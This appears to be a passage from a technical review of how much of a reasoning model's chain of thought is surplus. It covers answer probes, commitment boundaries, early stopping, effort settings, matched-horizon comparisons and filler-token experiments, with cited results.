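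Larger models settled on their answers earlier. Averaged over the whole trace, the best probe predicted the final answer on MMLU-Redux with 55% accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion and 88% for the full model. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models already know more of the answers, while smaller ones have to work them out. If so, a stronger model's trace contains more surplus for the same question.

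The probe's confidence can also be used to decide when to stop reasoning early, with the probe's prediction taken as the answer. According to the paper's summary, this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In the detailed results for R1, it saves 68% and 50% respectively, keeping 97% of the original accuracy on both. The figures presumably differ because the thresholds do.

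### The sentence at which the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a model commits to an answer. They truncated each trace after each sentence in turn, closed the thinking section, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and let the model complete the answer. The step confidence pᵢ is the probability of the most likely first token of the answer after *i* sentences of reasoning. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. If confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning and 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92 after the next three sentences, the boundary is the second sentence.

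Every trace has a largest increase in confidence, and therefore a boundary, but Scalena and colleagues found that this boundary is sharp. Across 3,119 traces from the smaller model gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its initial and final levels in all the traces they analyzed.

In Google's Gemma 4 26B, 77–87% of the tokens, depending on the test, came after the boundary, when the answer had already settled. In gpt-oss-20b, 32–57% did. Scalena and colleagues call these tokens epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without influencing it. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it. Counts of such words, like those of Massoli and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence of whether the answer has settled.

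To test whether the late text matters, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 by up to 5 in either direction. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. With 50% altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The early and late tests differ in more than which numbers were altered. When the researchers altered the early numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover. When they altered the late numbers, they left the early reasoning intact, and in many traces it probably already contained the answer. Even so, 28% of answers changed when half the late numbers were wrong, so the model did not always ignore its late text. A fairer test would let the model write its own continuation after the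 corrupted early part.

Scalena and colleagues trained probes on MATH-500 to recognize the boundary during generation. The largest median saving they report is 55%, which Gemma reached on MATH-500 and Qwen3-14B on one of the other tests. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of tokens but kept only 89% of the full-trace accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the same probe saved 6% of tokens while accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

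### Task difficulty or model family?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that the amount of surplus reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family has a stronger effect. Much of this disagreement probably comes from which questions each group studied. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace for which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. Boppana and colleagues found the most surplus in these cases. The remaining questions are all fairly hard for the model, so differences between families stand out more.

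Because this filter drops questions that need no reasoning, the measured average surplus is smaller than it would be in ordinary use. The filter also requires a large gain in confidence, which favors traces where confidence jumps sharply, so the boundary may be less abrupt in general.

The results of Boppana and colleagues also vary by model. On MMLU-Redux, gpt-oss-120b and R1 have nearly the same probe gap, but on GPQA-Diamond the gap is 0.227 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.012 for R1.

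*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find every candidate answer in the traces of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. The share of tokens after the first candidate ranged from 17% to 48% across models. It also varied with difficulty. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer saved 49% of its tokens on MATH-500 but only 23% on the harder AIME 2025. Difficulty depends on the model, since a question that a large model answers from memory may require a long calculation from a small one.

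### Does an early answer make the rest surplus?

A probe shows that hidden states contain information about the coming answer, but not that the model uses it. The probe may even be detecting something other than the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) points out that a model's hidden states must contain an option's name just before the model writes it, whether or not the model will choose that option.

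They tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, using hidden states from just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the name about to appear with 97% accuracy. Another, trained on the same states to predict the final answer, reached 22%, against a chance level of 19%. The final answer became readable mainly when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before that point and 86% one token before.

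That does not account for the results on MMLU-Redux. Han and colleagues applied an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues to Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. It predicted the final answer 63 percentage points better than always guessing the most common letter, and still 40 points better at positions before the trace had referred to any option. Early answers on such questions therefore seem to carry real information about the final choice. To test whether the model uses this information, Han and colleagues pushed its hidden states toward a different answer. The push changed none of 400 answers, even at the point where the model writes its answer, so the method failed and the experiment left the question open.

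Forced answers avoid part of this problem because the model itself produces them. But interruptions are rare in training, so forcing an answer can distort the measurement in either direction. For example, the model may fail to give an answer it could have given under normal conditions, which makes the trace look more necessary than it is. Boppana and colleagues suspect this happened with the smaller versions of R1, whose forced answers were often less accurate than the probe.

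The model may also carry on reasoning in its answer after being forced to stop. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for signs of this, such as "wait" or a reopened thinking section. They found such signs in nearly 50% of these answers from Qwen3.5-4B, but in almost none from gpt-oss-20b. When reasoning moves into the answer, the deleted part of the trace looks like surplus even though the model has only written it elsewhere.

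This may explain why *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection...* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 needs only 256 thinking tokens to reach 95% of its unrestricted accuracy on MATH-500 and on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. However, the limit applied only to the thinking section, and the model could still write a long solution as its answer.

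*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) allowed forced answers of up to 48 tokens and got a very different result for the same model. Among traces still running on the harder MATH-500 problems, forced-answer accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, so those traces still had plenty of useful reasoning left after token 256. The earlier result may also have a scoring problem, because Oladri and colleagues measured an unrestricted accuracy of only 62.5% on MATH-500, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured 77.5% on 80 of the harder problems with a tighter limit.

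### How often late reasoning rescues an answer

A late check that usually confirms the answer can still be useful. Whether it is surplus depends on how often it finds a problem and how the model responds when it does.

Kang and colleagues analyzed 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models. Over 90% of the stretches between one candidate answer and the next repeated the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first candidate answer used 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

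The reasoning after the first candidate answer looks more useful when measured by errors than by accuracy. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, or about a quarter more wrong answers. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Some of this loss may have occurred because the small model Kang and colleagues used to detect candidate answers stopped some traces too soon.

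Late reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 would have answered correctly if stopped, and let it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. But from 348 of the points, the model still answered correctly in all four continuations, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

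In their most informative experiment, they added a sentence at 90 of these points in which the model appeared to notice a mistake and announced a wrong answer. The model was then correct only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when allowed to continue, which is almost exactly its rate without the inserted sentence. The original correct working was still in the text, so the model may have recovered by rereading it instead of solving the problem again. Either way, reasoning that would have changed nothing in an undisturbed trace changed the outcome when there was an error to correct.

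This weakens the claim that text after the commitment boundary has no influence. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how this later text affects forced answers, and that it may serve other purposes. For example, readers may need it. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model rate how well the remaining reasoning supported correct answers, and traces cut by early stopping scored lower than full traces in 63 of 64 comparisons.

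The extra text may also be useful in training. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces cut at the first candidate answer and on traces cut at the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Training on the longer traces made the models about 4 points more accurate, nearly all because their first answers were more often correct.

### How much could a model drop?

Zhou and colleagues estimated the surplus by stopping each trace at its best checkpoint, which they chose using the correct answer. On MATH-500, this reduced token use by 39% for both the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of R1, and raised accuracy by 1.8 and 2.5 points respectively. The estimate is rough because they checked only every 512 tokens, and a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off about two-fifths of the traces.

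A stopping rule without access to the correct answer does much worse. Zhou and colleagues tried 44 such rules on the smaller model. None improved accuracy while saving tokens, and those that saved tokens lost between 0.9 and 45.5 points of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten methods on five other models and found that most failures came from stopping too early. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) calls an exit premature when the answer at that point is wrong but the full trace would have corrected it.

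Probes can be especially fragile. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to detect when a model first reaches its final answer, and shortened traces by 14–55% on average across four tests. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the probe for an 8-billion-parameter version of R1, accuracy on mathematics and science was 29%, compared with 77% for full reasoning. These results suggest that traces do contain surplus, but that it is hard to locate while the model is still writing.

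Surplus of this size could account for many of the reported reductions, but perhaps not the largest ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues cut the output of a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 by over 70%, compared with the 39% that Zhou and colleagues could save and the 48% that Kang and colleagues found after the first answer in their most repetitive model. The studies used different tests and token limits, and longer original traces may contain more surplus. Unless those traces contained much more surplus, a reduction of over 70% must also have shortened the reasoning before the first answer.

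## Does the model reason better per token, or only stop sooner?

A plot of final accuracy against trace length can't show whether a model with shorter traces reasons better per token, because it leaves out how accurate the original model already was at the shorter length. The original may have settled on its answers by then, so that training only removed the text that followed. This is plausible, since *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that models write 760 more tokens on average after their answer last changes. Or the original may still have been working out its answers at that point, and the trained model reaches its answers in fewer tokens.

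### Why a token cap is not enough

One way to test whether a shortened model only stops sooner is to cap the original model at the same length. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*. They had trained two versions of the model to use less reasoning, and these averaged 1,886 and 2,026 tokens and scored 61.0% and 62.3% on four mathematics tests. The original model scored 62.4% with a cap of 8,192 tokens, but only 31.9% with a cap of 2,048. Zeng and colleagues call this gap direct evidence that training a model to reason more briefly is not equivalent to cutting off its output.

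However, the cap interrupted 93.3% of the original model's runs, and a run cut off in the middle of a calculation usually has no answer to score. In one of the paper's examples, with a larger model and a cap of 8,192 tokens, the model had worked out the correct answer, 117, but the text broke off at "answer is 11" and was marked wrong. The trained models also had a looser limit of 8,192 tokens, and one of them averaged 2,532 on AIME 2025. The 30-point gap shows that the trained models finish their work, but not that their first 2,048 tokens contain better reasoning.

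Models can be much less accurate when they run out of tokens before finishing. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model limited to 512 tokens was right in 99.0% of the runs it finished and 31.8% of those it didn't. Some of that gap exists because easy questions take fewer tokens to finish. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested small models on auction bids and found that four of them lost mainly because they ran out of tokens. Nearly all of their loss disappeared when they could use up to 4,096 tokens.

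The token budget can change how much shortening a researcher measures. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) warns that when unfinished responses count as wrong, a fixed budget confounds reasoning length with whether the model finishes. Its method cut a 4-billion-parameter model's thinking on a mathematics test by 1.6% with a 4,096-token budget, but by 13.0% with a 16,384-token budget.

### Comparing two runs at the same token

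*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) instead compares the answers available from two runs on the same question after the same number of reasoning tokens, B (a matched horizon). One run is ordinary, and the other uses a prompt or setting that shortens the reasoning.

If a run is still going at token B, they force an answer by giving the model the first B tokens of the stored trace and taking the most probable answer letter. If a run finished before B, they keep the answer it gave. They store the trace as token IDs because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so converting it back from text could shift the cut.

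A prompt that asks for brevity might also affect the forced answer directly. Carlon and colleagues therefore repeat the measurement with both traces placed after the same ordinary prompt, so any remaining difference must come from the traces.

Even at the same token, one run may have finished while the other is still working. They therefore divide the pairs into four groups and write the overall difference in accuracy as

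Δ(B) = Σ (share of pairs in the group) × (accuracy difference within the group).

The following numbers are invented, for 100 pairs stopped at 512 tokens.

| State at 512 tokens | Pairs | Shorter-reasoning run minus longer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unfinished | 40 | +2 points | +0.8 |
| Only the shorter-reasoning run finished | 45 | +30 points | +13.5 |
| Both finished | 12 | 0 points | 0.0 |
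| Only the longer-reasoning run finished | 3 | −20 points | −0.6 |
| All pairs | 100 | | +13.7 |

Nearly all of the total comes from the 45 pairs in which only the shorter run had finished, so it is weak evidence that the shorter runs make much better use of their tokens. Where both runs were still reasoning, the difference is 2 points, which adds less than a point to the total.

Even so, this result would not prove that the model reasons as before and only stops sooner. If the shorter run had ended at token 300 with the same reasoning as the longer run, then by token 512 the longer run would contain that reasoning plus 212 more tokens, and its forced answer should be about as good or better. A 30-point gap means either that the forced answer doesn't reflect the reasoning already in the longer run, or that the shorter run's reasoning reached a conclusion more directly.

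Pairs in which neither run has finished provide a cleaner test. If the shorter-reasoning model only stops earlier, there should be no difference between the two runs. If it instead words its steps more briefly, selects which steps to write out, or does some steps internally, it should do better, because it gets more done in the same number of tokens. The test can therefore distinguish earlier stopping from the other three explanations, but not those three from each other.

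### Giving Qwen3-14B a token limit

Carlon and colleagues first tested a prompt that told Qwen3-14B how many reasoning tokens it could use, asked for a suitable strategy and told it to answer once it had enough evidence. They used all 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. They generated three pairs of runs per question and stopped both runs in each pair at the announced limit.

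| Announced limit | GPQA: median length | GPQA: accuracy difference | MMLU-Pro: median length | MMLU-Pro: accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,487 | | 1,094 | |
| 512 | 3,741 | −0.5 | 885 | +2.0 |
| 2,048 | 3,647 | +0.7 | 881 | +0.7 |
| 8,192 | 3,699 | +0.7 | 929 | −0.9 |
| 16,384 | 3,925 | +1.3 | 905 | +0.1 |

The prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12–17%, but accuracy at equal token counts did not consistently improve. Only the 2.0-point gain on MMLU-Pro has a 95% interval that excludes zero (0.4 to 3.7).

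The budget also had little effect on the length of the model's reasoning. Only 1.9% of runs on GPQA stayed within a limit of 512. Carlon and colleagues measured how length responds to the budget with a slope on logarithmic scales, where 1 would mean that doubling the budget doubles the length. The slopes were 0.012 on GPQA and 0.018 on MMLU-Pro, so a budget 32 times as large lengthens the reasoning by only about 4% and 6%, respectively.

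The number did reach the model's hidden states. At the end of the prompt, a probe identified which of the four limits the model had received with 94% accuracy on GPQA and 91% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 25%. After 64 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy was 26% on both. A simpler probe could still detect whether the prompt had contained the instruction, with 59–70% accuracy against a chance level of 50%. This fits a model that registers a general request for brevity and doesn't count down, but it isn't conclusive, because attention lets the model retrieve the number from the prompt without copying it into later hidden states.

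### Asking for an early answer

Another instruction, which had no number, worked better. It told Qwen3-14B to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly. Carlon and colleagues compared it with ordinary generation and seven other prompts on the 500 MMLU-Pro questions, with eight runs per question and prompt. Median length fell from 1,083 to 679 tokens. At 512 tokens, accuracy rose 3.8 points (95% interval 2.1 to 5.6), from 59.7% to 63.5%.

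Prompts that gave the actual stopping point did no better than prompts that gave a wrong one, with differences of at most 0.2 points. So the gain did not come from planning around a deadline.

With both traces placed after the ordinary prompt, the gain was 3.1 points and divided as follows.

| State at 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Concise run minus ordinary | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unfinished | 61.9% | +2.7 | +1.7 |
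| Only the concise run finished | 17.8% | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Both finished | 18.7% | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Only the ordinary run finished | 1.7% | −6.0 | −0.1 |

More than half of the gain came from pairs in which both runs were still reasoning. The runs in these pairs differed by 2.7 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0), so earlier stopping is probably not the whole explanation. The shorter-reasoning runs in these pairs seem to have made more progress after the same number of tokens.

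The reason is less clear. The concise runs may have contained better steps, or the same steps in fewer words, so that more steps fit into 512 tokens. They may also have included a tentative answer sooner, as the instruction encouraged. The forced answer would then reflect that tentative answer, even if the reasoning behind it was no better.

The advantage may also fade by 2,048 tokens, where the gain was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.4 to 2.4. When the model wrote out a short answer instead of having its letter probabilities read, the gain was 2.2 points (0.7 to 3.7), so the result depends partly on how the answer is obtained. Among the 644 pairs still unfinished at 2,048 tokens, the difference was 0.5 points, with an interval of about 5 points either way.

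Carlon and colleagues also tested longer limits and GPQA, in runs for which they had no stored token counts. On GPQA, the concise instruction made almost no difference to accuracy at 512 tokens (+0.2 points). On MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy by 4.9 points at 512 tokens but lowered it by 2.7 points at 16,384, where nearly every run finished within the limit.

### Effort settings in gpt-oss

OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to reason at low, medium or high effort. For each question, Carlon and colleagues let a low- or medium-effort run finish, cut a high-effort run at the same length and read both answers in the same way. The table gives the accuracy of the finished run, followed by that of the cut high-effort run.

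| Model and test | Low effort against cut high effort | Medium effort against cut high effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA | 55.9% and 41.4% (+14.5) | 64.9% and 47.5% (+17.4) |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro | 64.2% and 43.3% (+20.9) | 72.4% and 54.4% (+18.0) |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 65.0% and 41.4% (+23.6) | 68.5% and 44.9% (+23.6) |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro | 75.5% and 49.2% (+26.3) | 79.1% and 54.9% (+24.2) |

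These differences are large, but the comparison favors the lower-effort run because the high-effort run is cut at the point where the lower-effort run stopped. The lower-effort run has always just reached a conclusion there, while the high-effort run is nearly always still partway through its reasoning. In the low-effort comparisons, the cut high-effort runs were hardly more accurate than the same models with no reasoning, which scored between 39% and 48% in a separate set of runs. Either high-effort runs use their first tokens for groundwork, or forcing an answer recovers little of what they have worked out.

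To see how much depends on finishing, Carlon and colleagues also stopped every run at 512 tokens. Lower effort was now ahead by 2.8 to 19.0 points. The largest positive contribution in all eight comparisons, 3.4 to 15.8 points, came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. For low-effort gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, these were 74% of all pairs and contributed 15.8 of the 19.0 points. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and none of the differences within them was clearly different from zero.

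They conclude that lower effort gives better early answers mainly because it finishes sooner. The totals support this, but the unfinished pairs are weak evidence that the reasoning itself is no better. By 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro, low-effort gpt-oss-20b had finished in 94% of pairs, and the remaining runs are those where the model found the question hard. High effort was unfinished in about three-quarters of pairs, including many runs that were going to be long anyway. Comparing these unfinished runs is therefore likely to make low effort look worse than it is. The intervals are also too wide to detect a gain as small as Qwen's 2.7 points. For low-effort gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the difference between unfinished runs was 10.6 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 22.8.

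Comparing runs near the start of the trace reduces this selection. Carlon and colleagues tracked the odds of the correct answer over the first 128 tokens, using only pairs in which both runs continued past that point, which kept most of the medium-effort runs. On MMLU-Pro, medium effort raised the odds by an average factor of about 1.2 for gpt-oss-20b and 1.7 for gpt-oss-120b compared with high effort, and both intervals exclude no difference. On GPQA there was no clear difference. So medium effort may have an advantage per token on some questions, though it's much smaller than the gaps in the table suggest.

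In the first 256 tokens, gpt-oss-20b also writes more digits and mathematical operators at low effort than at high effort, and mentions fewer alternative strategies. A classifier that saw only the first 64 tokens identified the effort setting with 70% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Low-effort text is evidently not just high-effort text with the end cut off. It is harder to say whether the difference lies in the wording or in the choice of steps, because either could produce denser calculation.

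### Confidence and final accuracy

Accuracy measures only whether the most probable option is correct. Log loss is the surprisal of the correct option, so it also penalizes confident mistakes. The finished lower-effort runs had worse log loss than the cut high-effort runs in all eight comparisons. On GPQA, low-effort gpt-oss-120b averaged 8.9 nats, against 3.4 for the cut high-effort runs.

The poor log loss comes from a minority of very confident errors. When a finished lower-effort run was wrong, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 80–100% of cases, compared with 0.3–25% for wrong answers from cut high-effort runs. This is roughly what one would expect once a trace has stated its conclusion, because the model then repeats that letter whether it is right or wrong. The Brier score, which limits the effect of any one mistake by using squared errors, was better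 at lower effort in seven of the eight comparisons. Poor log loss therefore reflects the model's commitment to an answer more than the quality of the earlier steps, but it matters to anyone who uses these probabilities to decide whether to trust an early answer.

High effort can also overtake lower effort when the model is allowed to finish reasoning. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), gpt-oss-20b answered 160 questions about the best explanation for an observation, scoring 82.5% at low effort and 86.3% at high effort. On the third of the questions that people found hardest, it scored 53.8% at low effort and 69.2% at high effort. Much of the gain from high effort therefore comes late and on hard questions, so a comparison at 512 tokens would miss it.

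### How far to trust a forced answer

These comparisons assume that a forced answer reflects the reasoning before it. Carlon and colleagues checked this by replacing the start of a trace with other text of the same length. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-14B was right 52% of the time, averaged over several stopping points. Accuracy was 43% with the same tokens in random order, 39% with random tokens, and 34% with reasoning from another question. The results for gpt-oss-20b followed the same order. The forced answer therefore depends on reasoning about the particular question, and coherent reasoning about a different question lowers accuracy more than random tokens do. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes the gains from longer partial traces mainly to relevant content, not length.

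Another control used 96 artificial questions that contained no clue to the answer. One scripted trace stated the correct letter at once, and another stated it only after token 64. Forced answers at 64 tokens were 100% correct for the early script and 25% correct for the late one, which is chance. By 512 tokens, both were at 100%. The measure can detect an answer that appears sooner, but the early script contains no better reasoning than the late one, so stating the answer early can produce an advantage by itself.

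Forced answers may understate what an unfinished trace contains. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), the forced answers of seven reasoning models were 56.4% correct on average, while another model, Jev, reached 64.8% by reading the same cut traces. Some of that difference may come from Jev knowing more, rather than from information in the traces that the forced answers missed. For gpt-oss at least, the advantage of lower effort did not depend on reading answers from letter probabilities, since it was still 15.5 to 25.9 points when the models wrote out short answers.

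A forced answer also shows only what the model would answer at that point, and a partial trace that yields a poor answer now may still help the model reach a correct one later. Carlon and colleagues took the first 512 tokens of Qwen3-14B traces that had ended in wrong answers on GPQA. Forced answers at that point were correct 30% of the time, compared with 38% when the model could continue at length. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) measures this later benefit more directly. It lets a model continue from a partial trace for up to 1,024 more reasoning tokens and compares its success with that of fresh attempts that use the same total number of tokens. Without a similar test for the effort settings, it remains possible that the early tokens of a high-effort run are more useful than their forced answers suggest.

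### Would a model trained to be brief behave the same way?

The main experiments tested prompts on one model family and effort settings on the other, so they can't establish which is better at improving early answers. They also rely on multiple-choice questions, where a model may pick the right option without solving the problem. On open-ended mathematics, finished lower-effort gpt-oss runs scored 33.5 to 42.0 points higher than high-effort runs cut at the same length. The token-limit prompt again gave Qwen3-14B no clear gain. These mathematics results come from a single run per question and setting.

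A more serious gap is that Carlon and colleagues did not train a model with a length penalty. A prompt can only elicit behavior the model already has, while training could teach it new steps or lead it to carry out some steps in its hidden states. The results from prompting Qwen therefore don't establish what happened in the models whose reasoning Liu, Dong and colleagues or Massoli and colleagues shortened.

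*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closer, although its main method has no length penalty. Qi, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and cut its thinking at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each cut the model had to summarize its best answer, and it earned a reward if that answer was correct. The trained model was more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO at every thinking budget they tested, up to 8,000 tokens.

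This looks like better reasoning per token, but the training also taught the model to extract answers from unfinished thinking. One variant, whose thinking was rewarded only at the full 8,000 tokens, also beat GRPO at every budget. Qi and colleagues attribute its gain to training the summaries separately and to less noisy reward estimates. Better summaries could therefore explain some of the improvement at small budgets, even if the thinking had not changed. The paper's accuracy curves also combine finished and unfinished runs, so we can't tell from them how much of the advantage comes from finishing sooner.

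## Do the extra words carry reasoning, or only give the network more time?

Qwen3-14B's concise runs may have made faster progress because they used fewer words per step. But dropping words helps only if those words contributed nothing to the answer. Reading the words can't show whether they did, because even a phrase that carries no reasoning gives the network more forward passes.

### Content and computation

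Each token adds content to the text and gives the network another forward pass. Once "340" is in the text, the network doesn't have to work out 17 × 20 again. Even if a token is only a dot, later tokens can use the hidden states computed at its position. A developer can safely cut an empty phrase if it contributes only through its content. But if the network uses the phrase's forward passes to work on the problem, cutting it may lower accuracy even though a reader would see nothing missing.

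The two contributions also differ in how long a chain of steps they can support. Each layer combines results from the layer below, at the current position and at earlier ones, so in a network with 60 layers, a calculation can pass through at most 60 layers on its way to the answer, however many dots stand in between. The dots let the network work on different parts of the problem at different positions. Writing down a result allows a longer chain, because the token chosen at the top layer enters the next forward pass at the bottom, and the next step can use all 60 layers again. If each step took 15 layers, dots would allow at most four steps in a row, while a model that wrote down each result could keep going.

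Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved a precise version of this for an idealized network with a fixed number of layers. With blank tokens, the network can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems. Earlier proofs had shown that a written chain of thought lets it solve sequential problems outside that class. These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow longer, so they don't establish the limit for a particular model and question.

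### Longer traces with the same plan

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared short and long traces that the same model had written for the same question. They sampled each of 25 models many times and paired each trace with another at least 1.5 times as long. A language model then read both with the numbers hidden and had to confirm that they followed the same plan. The check is needed because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly. Without it, Qwen3-4B's longer traces were correct less often than its shorter ones, but the difference nearly disappeared when the plans matched.

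On MATH-500, 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate in their longer traces than in their shorter ones (95% interval −1.0 to 0.0). Five small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were 1.9 points more accurate in the longer traces (1.0 to 2.7). Other developers' models with the same base, teacher and training recipe showed no such gain, so Wang and Reid attribute it to something specific to the released weights. Models without reasoning training showed no clear effect on MATH-500, although Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points on the easier GSM8K.

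Another language model labeled the extra text without being told which trace was correct. Restatement and elaboration were no more common when only the longer trace was correct than when only the shorter one was. Checking was more common when only the longer trace was correct, for both the distilled and the independent models.

Two traces with the same plan can still differ in their steps. One may include a check that the other lacks, so the comparison mixes shorter wording with earlier stopping. It may also hide a small benefit of length, because a model that has trouble carrying out a plan will write more and be wrong more often. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a large benefit from extra words alone.

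### The same steps in more words

For tighter control, Wang and Reid rewrote traces from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMo-2-7B in a concise and a verbose style. In their example, a child has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles what is left. The concise version is three equations, and the verbose one uses a sentence for each. A classifier compared the arithmetic rewrites using graphs of their calculations and dependencies, and a language model judged the rewrites on all eight tests. Each target model then answered after reading a rewrite with the numbers masked to prevent copying.

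The verbose version did better in 25 of 32 combinations of model and test, typically by 1–4 points. This count is generous because it includes any combination where either method of checking the rewrites gives a positive result. With the language-model judge alone, the verbose version was ahead in 20 combinations. The 95% interval excludes zero in 15 of those 20, but also in six combinations where the verbose version did worse, four of which involve Qwen3-30B-A3B. Extra words can help one model and harm another. On a coin-flip test, verbose reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16.4 points and lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 20.6.

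In a stricter test that hid every number, the verbose version's advantage grew by a median factor of 3.24 on four arithmetic benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP word problems, it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. Wang and Reid conclude that the prose itself carries reasoning. It does, but the effect is this large partly because hiding the numbers leaves so little of the concise version. "6 + 8 = 14" becomes a row of placeholders, while the verbose version still contains the information that the child gave some toys away and doubled the rest.

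The words therefore repeat information that the equations normally supply, so cutting them is riskier when the equations are missing. A trace that keeps its numbers can lose most of its words. In another experiment, Wang and Reid compressed models' own reasoning from 300 words to about 27 and found no detectable loss of accuracy.

### Padding a trace with irrelevant text

Wang and Reid's most direct test of whether content or extra computation matters used reference solutions to GSM8K problems, rewritten at several lengths. Concise solutions of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5–73 points over answering directly. Wang and Reid then padded the concise solutions to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text, and compared them with fuller accounts of the same steps, which ran to about 139 words.

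| Model | Gain from adding padding | Further gain from reasoning in place of padding |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 points | +24.7 points |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Filler brought no clear gain for five of the six models, but for Mistral-7B it recovered about a sixth of the benefit of the fuller account. The claim in the paper's summary that filler recovers none of the benefit therefore holds only for the other five. The fuller account helped all six models, so its sentences contributed mainly through their content. The models also relied on that content when it was wrong, since replacing one correct step with an incorrect one lowered accuracy by 5–20 points.

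However, more content does not always help. On StrategyQA's commonsense questions, accuracy was lower with the longest version than with the concise one, by 4.4 points for Phi-3-mini and 3.6 for Yi-1.5-9B.

### Models that benefit from empty tokens

Padding didn't help these six models, but it may help others. Researchers have tested this with filler tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 300, in place of the reasoning. An early study, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023), found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

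*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a small network can learn to use dots to solve a problem called 3SUM. The task is to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, (1,0), (7,3) and (2,7) qualify because their first digits add up to 10, and so do their second digits. Each dot can hold the sum of two items, and the next layer can check for a third item that brings the total to zero. A network of 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

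But the network learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions made up of independent sums. Solutions whose later steps depended on earlier results did not teach it to do so. Most ordinary reasoning text has such dependent steps, which may be why the early commercial models gained nothing.

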